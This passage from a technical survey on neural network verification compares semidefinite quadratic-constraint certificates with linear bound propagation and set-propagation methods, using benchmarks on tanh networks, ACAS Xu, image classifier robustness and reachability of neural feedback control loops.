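Measuring how loose the semidefinite bound itself is requires networks small enough for an exact solver. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested 100 ReLU networks of each size, with two inputs and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They increased the size either by widening a single hidden layer or by stacking hidden layers of four neurons. In both cases, the bound from the standard semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues moved further from the exact value as the networks grew.

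They then used a tighter program, the doubly non-negative relaxation, which Brown and colleagues had derived from their exact formulation. It applies product constraints like (y₁ − z₁)(y₂ − z₂) ≥ 0 from the two-neuron example to every pair of neurons in the network. With all these constraints, the bound equalled the exact value in all but two instances.

This program is computationally demanding. On a toy network with k inputs and k hidden layers of k neurons, a general solver ran out of memory at k = 11 (121 hidden neurons). Zhang, Papalia and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks. They did not run a linear method for comparison, so their results only measure how conservative the semidefinite relaxation is.

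### Fitting quadratic constraints to tanh

Three quadratic constraints describe a ReLU exactly, but tanh has no such description. The textbook constraints for tanh are y(z − y) ≥ 0 and 1 − y² ≥ 0. For a positive input z, they allow every output between 0 and the smaller of z and 1. At z = 4 the neuron's output is 0.999, but an output of 0 also satisfies the constraints.

Khalife and colleagues replace these constraints with tighter ones that a computer fits to the curve and then proves. Each candidate is a quadratic function

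q(z, y) = c₁z² + c₂y² + c₃zy + c₄z + c₅y + c₆,

whose six coefficients are the unknowns. The procedure selects a short stretch of the curve and samples points from three places: that stretch, the whole curve, and the region off the curve that the constraint should exclude. A convex quadratic program then searches for coefficients that make q positive, by a small margin, at the points on the curve and negative by the same margin at the points off it. It can break some of these requirements at a penalty.

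For tanh, Khalife and colleagues used four overlapping intervals between −4 and 0. Two give constraints that bound the curve from above, and two give constraints that bound it from below. Because tanh is symmetric about the origin, reflecting these constraints gives four more. Adding 1 − y² ≥ 0 brings the total to nine constraints per neuron.

At this stage the candidates are only guesses, since a function can be positive at 5,000 sample points and negative somewhere between them. The proof covers the input range [−20, 20] with ten subintervals. On each one it replaces tanh with a polynomial p, which is a constant on the two outer subintervals and has degree seven on the eight inner ones, and it computes a limit δ on the error. The true curve must then lie in the band |y − p(z)| ≤ δ. To show that q is nonnegative throughout the band, a solver looks for an identity

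q = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …,

in which each g is a polynomial that is nonnegative on the band and each σ is a sum of squares. This is the S-procedure with polynomials in place of constant multipliers. Only candidates with such an identity on every subinterval go into the final set. Khalife and colleagues also checked the set with Frama-C, a program-verification tool.

The constraints hold only for neuron inputs between −20 and 20. Before applying them to a network, one must use interval arithmetic to confirm that every neuron's input stays within that range.

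### The tanh benchmark

Khalife and colleagues compared a semidefinite program built on these constraints with α-CROWN, run for 20 optimisation steps, and with two tools that propagate sets. CORA propagates zonotopes, which are boxes that a linear map has stretched and sheared. NNV propagates star sets, which are more flexible and are described by linear constraints. Khalife and colleagues generated 100 networks with random weights for each of 27 architectures, which combined 10, 20 or 40 inputs with 2, 4 or 6 hidden layers and 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. Every network had two outputs, and each input ranged over [−1, 1].

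Every method produced an interval for each output, and a narrower interval means a tighter certificate. The percentages in the table show how much wider (+) or narrower (−) the intervals were than those from the fitted constraints.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | α-CROWN width | Textbook QC width | Fitted QC time | Textbook QC time | α-CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
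| 10 | 2 | 16 | −1.5% | +72.4% | 0.59 s | 0.36 s | 3.35 s |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | −24.5% | +94.7% | 3.66 s | 0.65 s | 23.16 s |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | +2.0% | +87.7% | 10.82 s | 1.28 s | 4.03 s |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | +10.1% | +87.7% | 300.8 s | 14.6 s | 22.6 s |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | +2.6% | +38.7% | 1.65 s | 0.43 s | 3.80 s |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | −13.8% | +93.3% | 6.29 s | 0.84 s | 22.44 s |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | +18.7% | +73.0% | 17.67 s | 2.55 s | 3.29 s |
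| 40 | 6 | 64 | +24.8% | +84.4% | 378.0 s | 17.6 s | 21.7 s |

Neither α-CROWN nor the fitted quadratic method is always tighter. With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were 7.9% narrower on average, and up to 24.5% narrower on the deepest networks. With 64 neurons per layer, they were wider in every configuration, by up to 26.6%. Both extremes are measured relative to the quadratic method's width, so where α-CROWN did best, the quadratic intervals were about 32% wider than its own.

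Khalife and colleagues attribute the trend to the known loss of precision of linear relaxations on wide networks. It may also contribute that the nine fitted constraints are the same for every neuron, whereas α-CROWN draws its lines over each neuron's own interval. In a narrow network few neurons feed each sum, so the intervals tend to be shorter, and a line fits the curve closely over a short interval.

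CORA's intervals were between 10.0% and 36.4% wider than those from the fitted constraints, and NNV's were between 35.5% and 103.8% wider.

Across the 27 architectures, the textbook constraints gave intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider than the fitted constraints did, and in every row of the table they were wider than α-CROWN's. A semidefinite program therefore isn't always tighter than a linear method, and for tanh the result depended on how well the constraints followed the curve. The textbook pair is a weak baseline, though. Fazlyab and colleagues had already recommended bounding tanh from several points and intersecting the resulting regions, and the 2026 benchmark doesn't include that option.

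The textbook constraints took 40% to 95% less time than the fitted ones because they use two multipliers per neuron instead of nine. On the largest architecture in the benchmark, the fitted constraints took 378 seconds and α-CROWN took 21.7 seconds.

α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor in Google's cloud, while the other methods ran in MATLAB on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9 processor, so its runtimes are not directly comparable with theirs. α-CROWN's time hardly changed with the width of the network, which suggests that networks this small leave most of a graphics processor idle. The quadratic method was faster on the narrow networks, taking 3.66 seconds against α-CROWN's 23.16 in one case. CORA and the quadratic method ran on the same desktop, so their times can be compared more directly. On the largest architecture, CORA took 0.123 seconds, about 1/3,000 of the time the quadratic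 method needed, but its intervals were 29.1% wider.

Khalife and colleagues also tested a trained network, a tanh controller for a fixed-wing aircraft with 27 inputs, 4 outputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They bounded the outputs in 360 directions to draw the output set in two dimensions. The quadratic bounds were on average 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's and 6.4% tighter than NNV's. The advantage over α-CROWN was smaller than on random networks of the same depth and width, where α-CROWN's intervals were 2.0% wider than the quadratic ones with 10 inputs and 18.7% wider with 40.

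The quadratic method took 28.5 seconds for all 360 directions, compared with 3.6 seconds for α-CROWN, 18.6 for NNV and 0.19 for CORA. It averaged about 0.08 seconds per direction, but took several seconds per bound on the random networks of similar size. Khalife and colleagues give no reason for the difference.

### Trained ReLU networks for collision avoidance

The paper's remaining network experiments use the ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers, ReLU activations and five outputs. The exact ReLU constraints need no fitting, so Khalife and colleagues tightened the certificate with the blockwise coupling described earlier and with better intervals for the hidden neurons.

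Semidefinite programs that bound a hidden layer's outputs in many directions can give tighter input intervals for the next layer. The directions include each neuron's output and 25 combinations chosen from the next layer's weights. The bounds enclose the layer's outputs in a polytope, and linear programs over that polytope give these intervals. Compared with interval arithmetic, this narrowed the intervals by 39.3% at the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% at the sixth. Adding more directions, such as sums and differences of pairs of neurons, raised the reduction at the deepest layer to between 96% and 98%.

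The next table gives the average width of the interval for the first output over the input box of the benchmark's first property. The methods rank in the same order on the other four outputs. The times for the quadratic methods are the reported solver time per bound multiplied by ten, because each network needs an upper and a lower bound on five outputs.

| Method | Average width | Time per network |
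|---|---|---|
| CORA | 5241.5 | 0.16 s |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s |
| Quadratic, no coupling | 182.2 | about 83 s |
| Quadratic, coupled | 128.2 | about 2,390 s |
| Quadratic, coupled, with better intervals | 93.1 | about 2,580 s, plus the interval step |

Even without coupling and with intervals from plain interval arithmetic, the quadratic constraints gave bounds half as wide as α-CROWN's. The full procedure gave bounds a quarter as wide. This is a much larger advantage than on the aircraft controller, although both sets of networks are trained. The ACAS Xu networks are three times as deep and use ReLUs instead of tanh units, so the two experiments can't separate the effect of depth from that of the activation function.

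Part of the gap comes from the intervals used for the neurons. When Khalife and colleagues gave α-CROWN the intervals from their own procedure, its output intervals shrank by about 33%. A reduction of that size would make the first output's interval roughly 250 wide, still 2.7 times the width of the best quadratic result. A semidefinite program can therefore also be used to tighten a linear method's bounds.

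Khalife and colleagues then proved three of the benchmark's safety properties for every network they apply to. The first property limits the first output to at most 1,500. The other two require that the first output is never the smallest of the five. For these, a single semidefinite program can search for nonnegative weights, not all zero, that make a weighted sum of the four differences (each other output minus the first) at most zero over the whole input set. Then for every input at least one difference is at most zero, so the first output is never strictly the smallest. Where the program found no proof, Khalife and colleagues split the input set and tried again on each part.

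All the widths in the table come from a single pass without branch and bound. Khalife and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, can find tighter or even exact output sets given enough time. The full quadratic procedure takes at least 43 minutes of solver time per network, about 800 times as long as α-CROWN's single pass. Khalife and colleagues don't report how narrow an interval α,β-CROWN could prove in that time.

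## How many inputs can each method certify as robust?

Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and most have far more neurons than the networks in the last section. Their usual score is verified accuracy at a fixed perturbation size. Which method scores best depends on the shape of the perturbation set. For a Euclidean ball, methods that use quadratic constraints certify far more images than purely linear ones. For a box, where each pixel varies independently, quadratic certificates had a large lead in 2020, but linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound has since taken the lead.

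### Euclidean perturbations

Chiu and colleagues compared nine methods on nine ReLU networks. Three classify MNIST, small grey images of handwritten digits, and six classify CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes. All the methods ran on the same machine with one graphics card. The table gives the verified accuracy on 200 test images. The ceiling is the share of images that the PGD attack failed to break.

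| Network | Neurons | ρ | Attack ceiling | SDP-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 41% | 1.5% | 29% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% | 20% | 7.5% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 3% | 0% | 33% |
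| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 7,934 | 24/255 | 52.5% | 43.5% | 18% | 6% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 9,838 | 24/255 | 50.5% | 46% | 31% | 22.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 6% | 2.5% | 47.5% |

The neuron counts include the pixels and the ten outputs, so the MLP, a fully connected network, has only 200 ReLUs. GCP-CROWN adds linear cuts and branch and bound to α-CROWN. The last column is for a simple certificate that multiplies the norms of the layers.

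The MLP is the only network on which every method finished, because the full semidefinite program was too slow to run on the other eight. Solved with a low-rank method, the full semidefinite program certified 53% of the 200 images. The upper bound was 54%, so at most two images remain undecided. The LP relaxation certified 9%. Both programs used the same neuron intervals and the same input ball, so the 44-point difference comes from the relaxation. The semidefinite program took about 0.3 hours per image, the LP relaxation 75 seconds and α-CROWN 1.2 seconds.

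SDP-CROWN keeps the speed of linear bound propagation but replaces the chords' offsets with a joint offset for the whole ball. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, it certified 63.5% of images at 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN certified 2.5% at 47 seconds. SDP-CROWN came within 10 points of the ceiling on every network except the MLP, where it certified 32.5%, less than each of the three branch-and-bound methods and far less than the full semidefinite program.

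Some looseness remains partly because SDP-CROWN encloses the possible inputs of each layer in a ball. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, which can be much thinner than the ball around it. Chiu and colleagues show how to extend the method to ellipsoids whose axes line up with the coordinate axes.

Branch and bound had a limit of 300 seconds per image and often used most of it. On the large MNIST network, GCP-CROWN and two related methods, BICCOS and β-CROWN, each averaged more than 300 seconds per image and certified no images.

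The earlier example of 100 ReLUs on a unit ball helps explain this. The true maximum of the sum of the outputs is 10, and the chords give 55. Splitting one neuron removes one chord, which lowers the bound by only about half a unit. Proving a limit of 20, twice the true maximum, takes at least 66 splits on every branch. Each combination of active and inactive neurons occurs somewhere in the ball, so no branch can be ruled out early, and the search needs at least 2⁶⁶ branches. The joint offset proves the exact limit of 10 without any splits.

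Verified accuracy is measured at a single perturbation size. Chiu and colleagues also plotted the proved margin, the lead of the correct class over a wrong one, as the perturbation grew. They averaged it over 90 cases, the nine wrong classes for each of ten images, on the MLP and the small and large CIFAR-10 networks. The size at which this average reaches zero is only a rough stand-in for the certified radius, because an image needs a positive margin against all nine wrong classes to be certified. SDP-CROWN's average margin was consistently the highest in the plot, so it reached zero last. The layer-norm certificate had the next highest. The LP relaxation, which ran only on the MLP, was slightly better than α-CROWN.

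### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

The layer-norm certificate in the table instead bounds how fast the network's output can change. A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that moving the input by a distance ρ moves the output vector by at most Lρ. L depends only on the network, so it can be computed once and used for every test image.

To turn L into a certified radius, let m be the lead of the correct class over a wrong class at the input x̂. In the notation used earlier, m = c·f(x̂), where c has the entry 1 for the correct class and −1 for the wrong one. The length of c is √2, so a perturbation of size ρ can reduce the lead by at most √2·Lρ. The network can't switch to that wrong class as long as

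ρ < m/(√2·L).

The certified radius is the smallest of these values over the wrong classes. For example, if L = 1, certifying an image at ρ = 0.3 requires the correct class's score to exceed every other class's score by at least 0.42.

The simplest valid L is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two vectors, so the product needs no factor for them. Chiu and colleagues call this certificate LipNaive and tighten it slightly by multiplying c into the last weight matrix before taking the norm.

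The quadratic-constraint version is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and other colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). It considers two arbitrary inputs and tracks the differences between the two runs of the network. Let Δz and Δy be the changes in a neuron's input and output. The slope constraint from DeepSDP holds for every neuron:

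Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

LipSDP then uses the S-procedure to find the smallest t for which t‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² is provably nonnegative, where Δx and Δf are the changes in the network's input and output. As in DeepSDP, the search for multipliers is a semidefinite program. The resulting Lipschitz constant is √t. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the same program for any activation function whose slope stays between two fixed numbers.

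A network with two inputs and two outputs shows what LipSDP can gain. Let the outputs be 2·max(0, x₁) and max(0, 2x₂). The first weight matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 2, and the second has 2 and 1. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. But the true constant is 2, because the factors of 2 act on different neurons and never multiply. LipSDP finds this value. With y₁ and y₂ for the outputs of the two ReLUs, the proof is

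4Δx₁² + 4Δx₂² − 4Δy₁² − Δy₂² = 8Δy₁(Δx₁ − Δy₁) + 2Δy₂(2Δx₂ − Δy₂) + 4(Δx₁ − Δy₁)² + (2Δx₂ − Δy₂)².

The multipliers are 8 and 2, and every term on the right-hand side is nonnegative.

On other networks, LipSDP's bound is no better than the product of the layer norms. The earlier toy network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. The slope constraints allow both ReLUs to have slope 1 at the same time, which never happens in the network, so the smallest constant LipSDP can prove is 2, which equals that product.

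LipSDP has three variants, which trade accuracy for speed. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer and is the fastest. LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for each pair of neurons, and its developers describe it as the most accurate. Its pairwise constraints apply the slope condition to the difference between two neurons, which can fail. For example, if one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0, both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. The constraint requires 1·(0 − 1) ≥ 0, which is false. A Lipschitz constant that relies on these pairwise multipliers may therefore be too small. DeepSDP's pairwise slope constraints are valid because they compare two points on the ReLU's graph, whereas those in LipSDP-Network compare two differences between points.

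For large networks, the LipSDP paper recommends splitting the network into shorter sub-networks, computing a constant for each in parallel and multiplying the results. This saves time but loses some accuracy, because multiplying constants loosens the bound, as it does in the layer-norm certificate.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) describes the product of norms as a trivial bound that LipSDP improves on. In the comparison by Chiu and colleagues, the improvement was tiny:

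| Network | Layer norms | LipSDP, two-layer pieces | LipSDP, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 29% (0.02 s) | 29.5% (19 s) | 30.5% (62 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 77.5% (0.1 s) | 78% (875 s) | 78.5% (0.9 h) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 39% (0.2 s) | 39% (1.7 h) | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 36.5% (0.2 s) | 37% (0.5 h) | 38.5% (1 h) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 33% (0.2 s) | 33.5% (1.2 h) | – |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 39.5% (0.3 s) | 39.5% (1.9 h) | – |

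The times are totals for the whole network, not per image. The unsplit version finished on three networks, where it certified two to four more images out of 200 than the layer norms did. Even the split version took too long on the remaining three of the nine networks.

The way Chiu and colleagues trained the networks probably explains most of this. They trained each network normally, then retrained it from scratch to imitate the first version's outputs, with a penalty on the spectral norms of its weights to keep its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. The penalty acts on the same norms that the simple certificate multiplies, so it leaves little for LipSDP to improve.

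The training also affects the rest of the comparison. Multiplying the layer norms certified more images than every linear method, with or without branch and bound, on eight of the nine networks, and took about a second or less. On a network trained without the penalty, the product of the norms would usually be much larger and certify far fewer images. The penalty also seems to reduce accuracy. The MLP classifies only 79% of clean MNIST images correctly, while the fully connected MNIST networks in the box experiments below reach 93% to 98%. Chiu and colleagues say they retrained the networks so that there would be meaningful robustness to certify. Their results therefore show how the methods compare on networks with small Lipschitz constants, but not how SDP-CROWN would do on an ordinarily trained network under Euclidean perturbations.

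### Box perturbations

For boxes, the early evidence also favoured the quadratic methods. Raghunathan and colleagues used their semidefinite program to certify 80%, 80% and 82% of the images on three fully connected MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues later found that the LP relaxation certified 39.5%, 79.4% and 26.6% on the same networks (*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, 2020).

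The two methods tie on the middle network, whose training included a linear certificate. The first network was trained against an earlier semidefinite bound, and the third had only adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Training can make a network easy for a linear method to verify, but most networks aren't trained that way. Dathathri and colleagues call a network verification-agnostic if its training did not take into account how it would be verified.

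Their own method, SDP-FO, solves the same semidefinite program with gradient steps on a graphics processor, so it can handle convolutional networks with 10,000 to 20,000 activations. Some of their results follow. CNN-A and CNN-B have the same layers as the CIFAR-10 networks of the same names in the Euclidean comparison, but different weights.

| Data | Network | Training | ε | Attack ceiling | SDP-FO | LP relaxation |
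|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MLP, 3 hidden layers | adversarial | 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST | MLP, 2 hidden layers | ordinary | 0.05 | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| MNIST | CNN-A | adversarial, 0.1 | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | CNN-A | adversarial, 0.3 | 0.3 | 80.0% | 43.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-A | adversarial, 2.2/255 | 2/255 | 53.8% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-A | adversarial, 4.4/255 | 2/255 | 49.4% | 40.0% | 38.9% |
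| CIFAR-10 | CNN-B | adversarial, 2.2/255 | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-B | adversarial, 4.4/255 | 2/255 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

The number after "adversarial" is the size of the attacks used in training. Doubling it on the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A raised the LP relaxation's verified accuracy from 5.8% to 38.9%, almost level with SDP-FO, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 68.7% to 56.4%. The size of the quadratic certificate's advantage on a given architecture therefore depends heavily on the training.

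SDP-FO came much closer to the ceiling on small networks than on large ones. For networks trained with attacks of size 2.2/255, it was 14 points below the ceiling on CNN-A and 31 points below on CNN-B. Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap was wider still in preliminary tests on larger networks. They conclude that scaling further will require a better formulation or a better optimiser.

Part of SDP-FO's gain over the 2018 results came from CROWN, a linear method. SDP-FO certified 91% of images on the adversarially trained MLP, compared with 82% for the original semidefinite program. When Dathathri and colleagues ran SDP-FO with the same interval-arithmetic bounds on the neurons as the original, its verified accuracy was 83.0%. With intervals from CROWN, it rose to 91.2%. The solver added little looseness. On ten images, the SDP-FO bound was on average 0.10 looser than the one from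 a standard solver, which in turn was 0.80 above the value that PGD reached.

On an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, SDP-FO certified 79.2% of images, compared with 34.4% for mixed-integer programming, an exact method, in an earlier study. An exact solver can certify fewer images than a relaxation if it runs out of time.

SDP-FO took up to about 15 minutes per instance on the fully connected networks and up to three hours on the convolutional ones, though most instances finished sooner. The standard solver took 25 minutes per instance on a four-core processor for the fully connected networks and would have needed petabytes of memory for the convolutional ones.

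Quadratic certificates have another advantage when the property is quadratic. Dathathri and colleagues verified the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a short numerical code back into an MNIST image. They checked that the squared distance between the original and reconstructed images stays below a threshold when the code moves within a box. A semidefinite program can include this distance directly, while a linear program must relax it first. SDP-FO verified half of the test images at a code perturbation of about 0.5 standard deviations, while interval arithmetic reached the same share at 0.01. Interval arithmetic is a weak baseline, and the experiment didn't include CROWN.

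### Splitting neurons instead

These box experiments used the LP relaxation without branch and bound, which splits neurons into active and inactive cases. Splitting makes a linear method much stronger, and sometimes a few splits are enough to beat a semidefinite program. In the earlier example with two neurons on the box [−1, 1]², the true maximum is 2, the LP relaxation gives 3 and the basic semidefinite program gives 2.414. Two splits and three linear bounds prove the exact maximum. If the first neuron is inactive, the chord for the second neuron bounds the sum by 2. If the first neuron is active, splitting the second makes the sum either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither can exceed 2.

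For branch and bound to work on large networks, each branch must be quick to bound. Each branch also adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0 for a neuron that the branch treats as active. A linear program can include this condition but is slow, while plain CROWN is fast but cannot use it. For example, suppose the bound in the active branch is c·f(x) ≤ 1 − z, where z = x₁ + x₂ and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The bound's maximum over the box is 3, at x₁ = x₂ = −1, but the branch excludes that point because z = −2 there.

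β-CROWN (*Beta-CROWN*, 2021) gives each split neuron a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z is nonnegative in the active branch, adding βz to an upper bound keeps it valid. In the example, the bound becomes 1 − z + βz, and β = 1 lowers its maximum from 3 to 1. In an inactive branch, the method subtracts βz instead. Any nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the program can improve the multipliers and the α-CROWN slopes together by gradient steps, without an LP solver.

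Like other branch-and-bound methods, β-CROWN can in principle settle every case. Both β-CROWN and SDP-FO can stop early and return the best bound so far, but more time helps SDP-FO only until it reaches the optimum of its relaxation. On the ten images above, most of the gap between SDP-FO's bound and the PGD value came from the relaxation or the attack, and extra gradient steps can't reduce that part. β-CROWN can keep improving even a looser starting bound by adding splits.

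The practical limit is the number of unstable neurons, which is usually manageable when the box is small and the network has been suitably trained. Chiu and colleagues note that branch and bound is effective under small Euclidean perturbations for the same reason, but becomes ineffective under larger ones.

Linear bound propagation has the strongest competition record on box perturbations. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on this method, won the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2023. The competition runs verification tools on shared benchmarks, many of them about robustness to small perturbations. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues, who developed a semidefinite method, called linear bound propagation the dominant approach to verification and noted that many highly ranked tools in the competition rely on it. They singled out box perturbations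 as the setting where linear bounds work particularly well.

Khalife and colleagues (2026) tested networks with at most 384 hidden neurons and ran α-CROWN without branch and bound, so their results don't overturn this ranking for classifiers.

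## How do reachable sets compare when a network controls a system?

A certificate for a network that controls a system has to track the state over time, so looseness at one step carries over to the next. Hu, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas extended DeepSDP to this setting in 2020 as Reach-SDP. A year later, a group at MIT replaced its semidefinite program with linear bounds to get Reach-LP. When the MIT group ran both methods on one small example, Reach-LP was about 2,500 times faster, but its sets had almost eight times the error.

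Both methods assume a linear system that moves in discrete steps,

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c,

where x is the current state, x⁺ the state one step later and u the network's control signal. Starting from a set of initial states, they compute a set that contains every possible x⁺, treat it as the new starting set and repeat. Suppose the system must end in a goal region after six steps without entering a forbidden region. The property holds if the sixth set lies inside the goal and none of the sets touches the forbidden region.

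### Why the network and the system belong in one calculation

The simplest approach bounds the network's output, then computes where the system could go if the control took any value in that range. This discards how the control depends on the state. For example, consider a system with one state, x⁺ = x + u, and a network with two ReLUs, y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x), whose output is u = ½y₂ − ½y₁. This output equals −x/2, so each step halves the state. If x starts in [−1, 1], the true reachable set after one step is [−½, ½].

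The network's exact output range is also [−½, ½]. If u can take any of these values at any state, x⁺ can be anywhere in [−1.5, 1.5]. This bound is three times as wide as the true set because the calculation includes cases where the controller pushes x outwards at x = 1, which it never does. After five steps the bound has grown to [−7.6, 7.6], while the true set has shrunk to [−1/32, 1/32].

Keeping u as a function of x avoids this. CROWN's lines are y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2 and y₁ ≥ x, which give u ≤ ¼ − ¾x. Adding the system's own x gives

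x⁺ ≤ ¼ + ¼x ≤ ½,

which is exact. The lower bound is exact by symmetry, and so is every later step.

### One step of Reach-SDP

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) reuses DeepSDP's matrix condition, M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0, with the system's state as the network's input.

M_in describes the current set of states. If flat faces bound the set, M_in contains products of pairs of the face inequalities, each with a nonnegative multiplier. An ellipsoid needs only one constraint. M_mid describes the neurons as before, but the network gains two layers. Real actuators have limits, so the system clips the control to an interval [u_min, u_max], and two ReLU layers reproduce the clipping exactly:

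w = u_min + max(0, π(x) − u_min), u = u_max − max(0, u_max − w),

where π(x) is the network's raw output.

The dynamics enter only through M_out, which encodes a·(Ax + Bu + c) − b for a chosen direction a. Minimising b places one flat face of the new set as close as possible, so a set with eight faces takes eight semidefinite programs per time step. The user has to choose the directions, and Hu and colleagues note that good ones are hard to find when there are many state variables. In that case they recommend ellipsoids, which take one program per step.

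In the one-state example the certificate fits on one line:

½ − x⁺ = ¼(1 − x²) + ½(y₁ − x) + ½y₂(−x − y₂) + ½(y₂ + x/2 − ½)² + ⅛(1 − x)².

The first three terms are nonnegative for every actual run, and the others are squares, so x⁺ ≤ ½.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on two systems. The first is the double integrator, an object on a line whose controller sets its acceleration. Its position p and velocity v follow p⁺ = p + v + ½u and v⁺ = v + u, with u between −1 and 1. The controller was a ReLU network with layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Using eight face directions, they proved that every state in a box around p = 2.75, v = 0 reaches a small box around the origin in six steps without violating the limits on position and speed. The second system is a four-rotor drone with six state variables, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 neurons. Using ellipsoids, they proved that the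 drone reaches its target region in ten steps of 0.1 seconds. They give no running times for either system.

### One step of Reach-LP

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, begin each step by running CROWN over the current set. This gives an upper and a lower linear function of the state for each component of the control. For a direction a,

a·x⁺ = a·Ax + (a·B)u + a·c.

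Reach-LP replaces each component of u with its upper line if its coefficient in a·B is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function m·x + n of the current state alone, as in the one-state example. The maximum of this function determines the position of the face.

If the current set is a polytope, finding that maximum takes a small linear program. If it is a box or a ball, the closed form from linear bound propagation gives the maximum without a solver. Everett and colleagues compared the two on the double integrator over five steps. The closed form took 0.017 seconds and the linear programming solver took 0.229 seconds, and both produced identical sets.

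The method also handles bounded noise in the sensors and the dynamics by adding the worst noise value in each direction to n. The version of Reach-SDP that Hu and colleagues published has no noise term.

### The double-integrator comparison

Everett and colleagues compared the methods on the double integrator with a smaller controller, two layers of 5 ReLUs. They trained it on 2,420 samples from a model predictive controller, which plans ten steps ahead each time it acts. The error they report is

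(area of the computed set) / (area of the smallest upright box around the sampled states) − 1.

An error of 0 means the computed set is no larger than the box around the samples, and an error of 207 means it is 208 times as large. Since the reference box comes from samples, the error may overstate how loose the computed set is. Everett and colleagues plot the error at every step but don't specify which step the table's figure describes. It is presumably the last.

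Areas exaggerate the differences a little, so the last column gives each error as a ratio of lengths, the square root of the area ratio.

| Method | Cells | Time | Error | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, network bounded separately | 1 | 0.023 s | 654,556 | 809 |
| Interval arithmetic with guided splitting, network bounded separately | – | 0.888 s | 70,218 | 265 |
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.017 s | 1,590 | 40 |
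| Reach-SDP | 1 | 42.57 s | 207 | 14 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 0.263 s | 34 | 5.9 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 670.26 s | 12 | 3.6 |

The first and third rows use the same relaxation of the same neurons and take about the same time. Keeping the control tied to the state cuts the error by a factor of about 410, while Reach-LP and Reach-SDP differ by a factor of 7.7. On this system, analysing the loop as a whole mattered more than the choice between lines and quadratic inequalities.

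Everett and colleagues report that Reach-LP is 4,000 times faster than Reach-SDP, but their own times give a factor of about 2,500. Their main claim is that Reach-LP on 16 cells has a fivefold lower error than Reach-SDP on the undivided set and runs 150 times faster. The figures in their table are slightly better, with a sixfold lower error and a 160-fold speedup. When both methods use 16 cells, Reach-SDP has the smaller error, 12 against 34, but takes more than 11 minutes to analyse ten neurons over five steps.

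No one reports a comparison at equal running time. In the 42.57 seconds that Reach-SDP needs for the whole set, Reach-LP could process about 2,600 cells, a grid of roughly 50 by 50. With that many cells, Reach-LP would probably be tighter than Reach-SDP is with 16.

### Why the conference version has different numbers

An earlier account of the same work, Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, gives other figures for what appears to be the same test:

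| Method | Cells | Conference time | Conference error | Journal time | Journal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.63 s | 848 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 20.31 s | 206 | 42.57 s | 207 |
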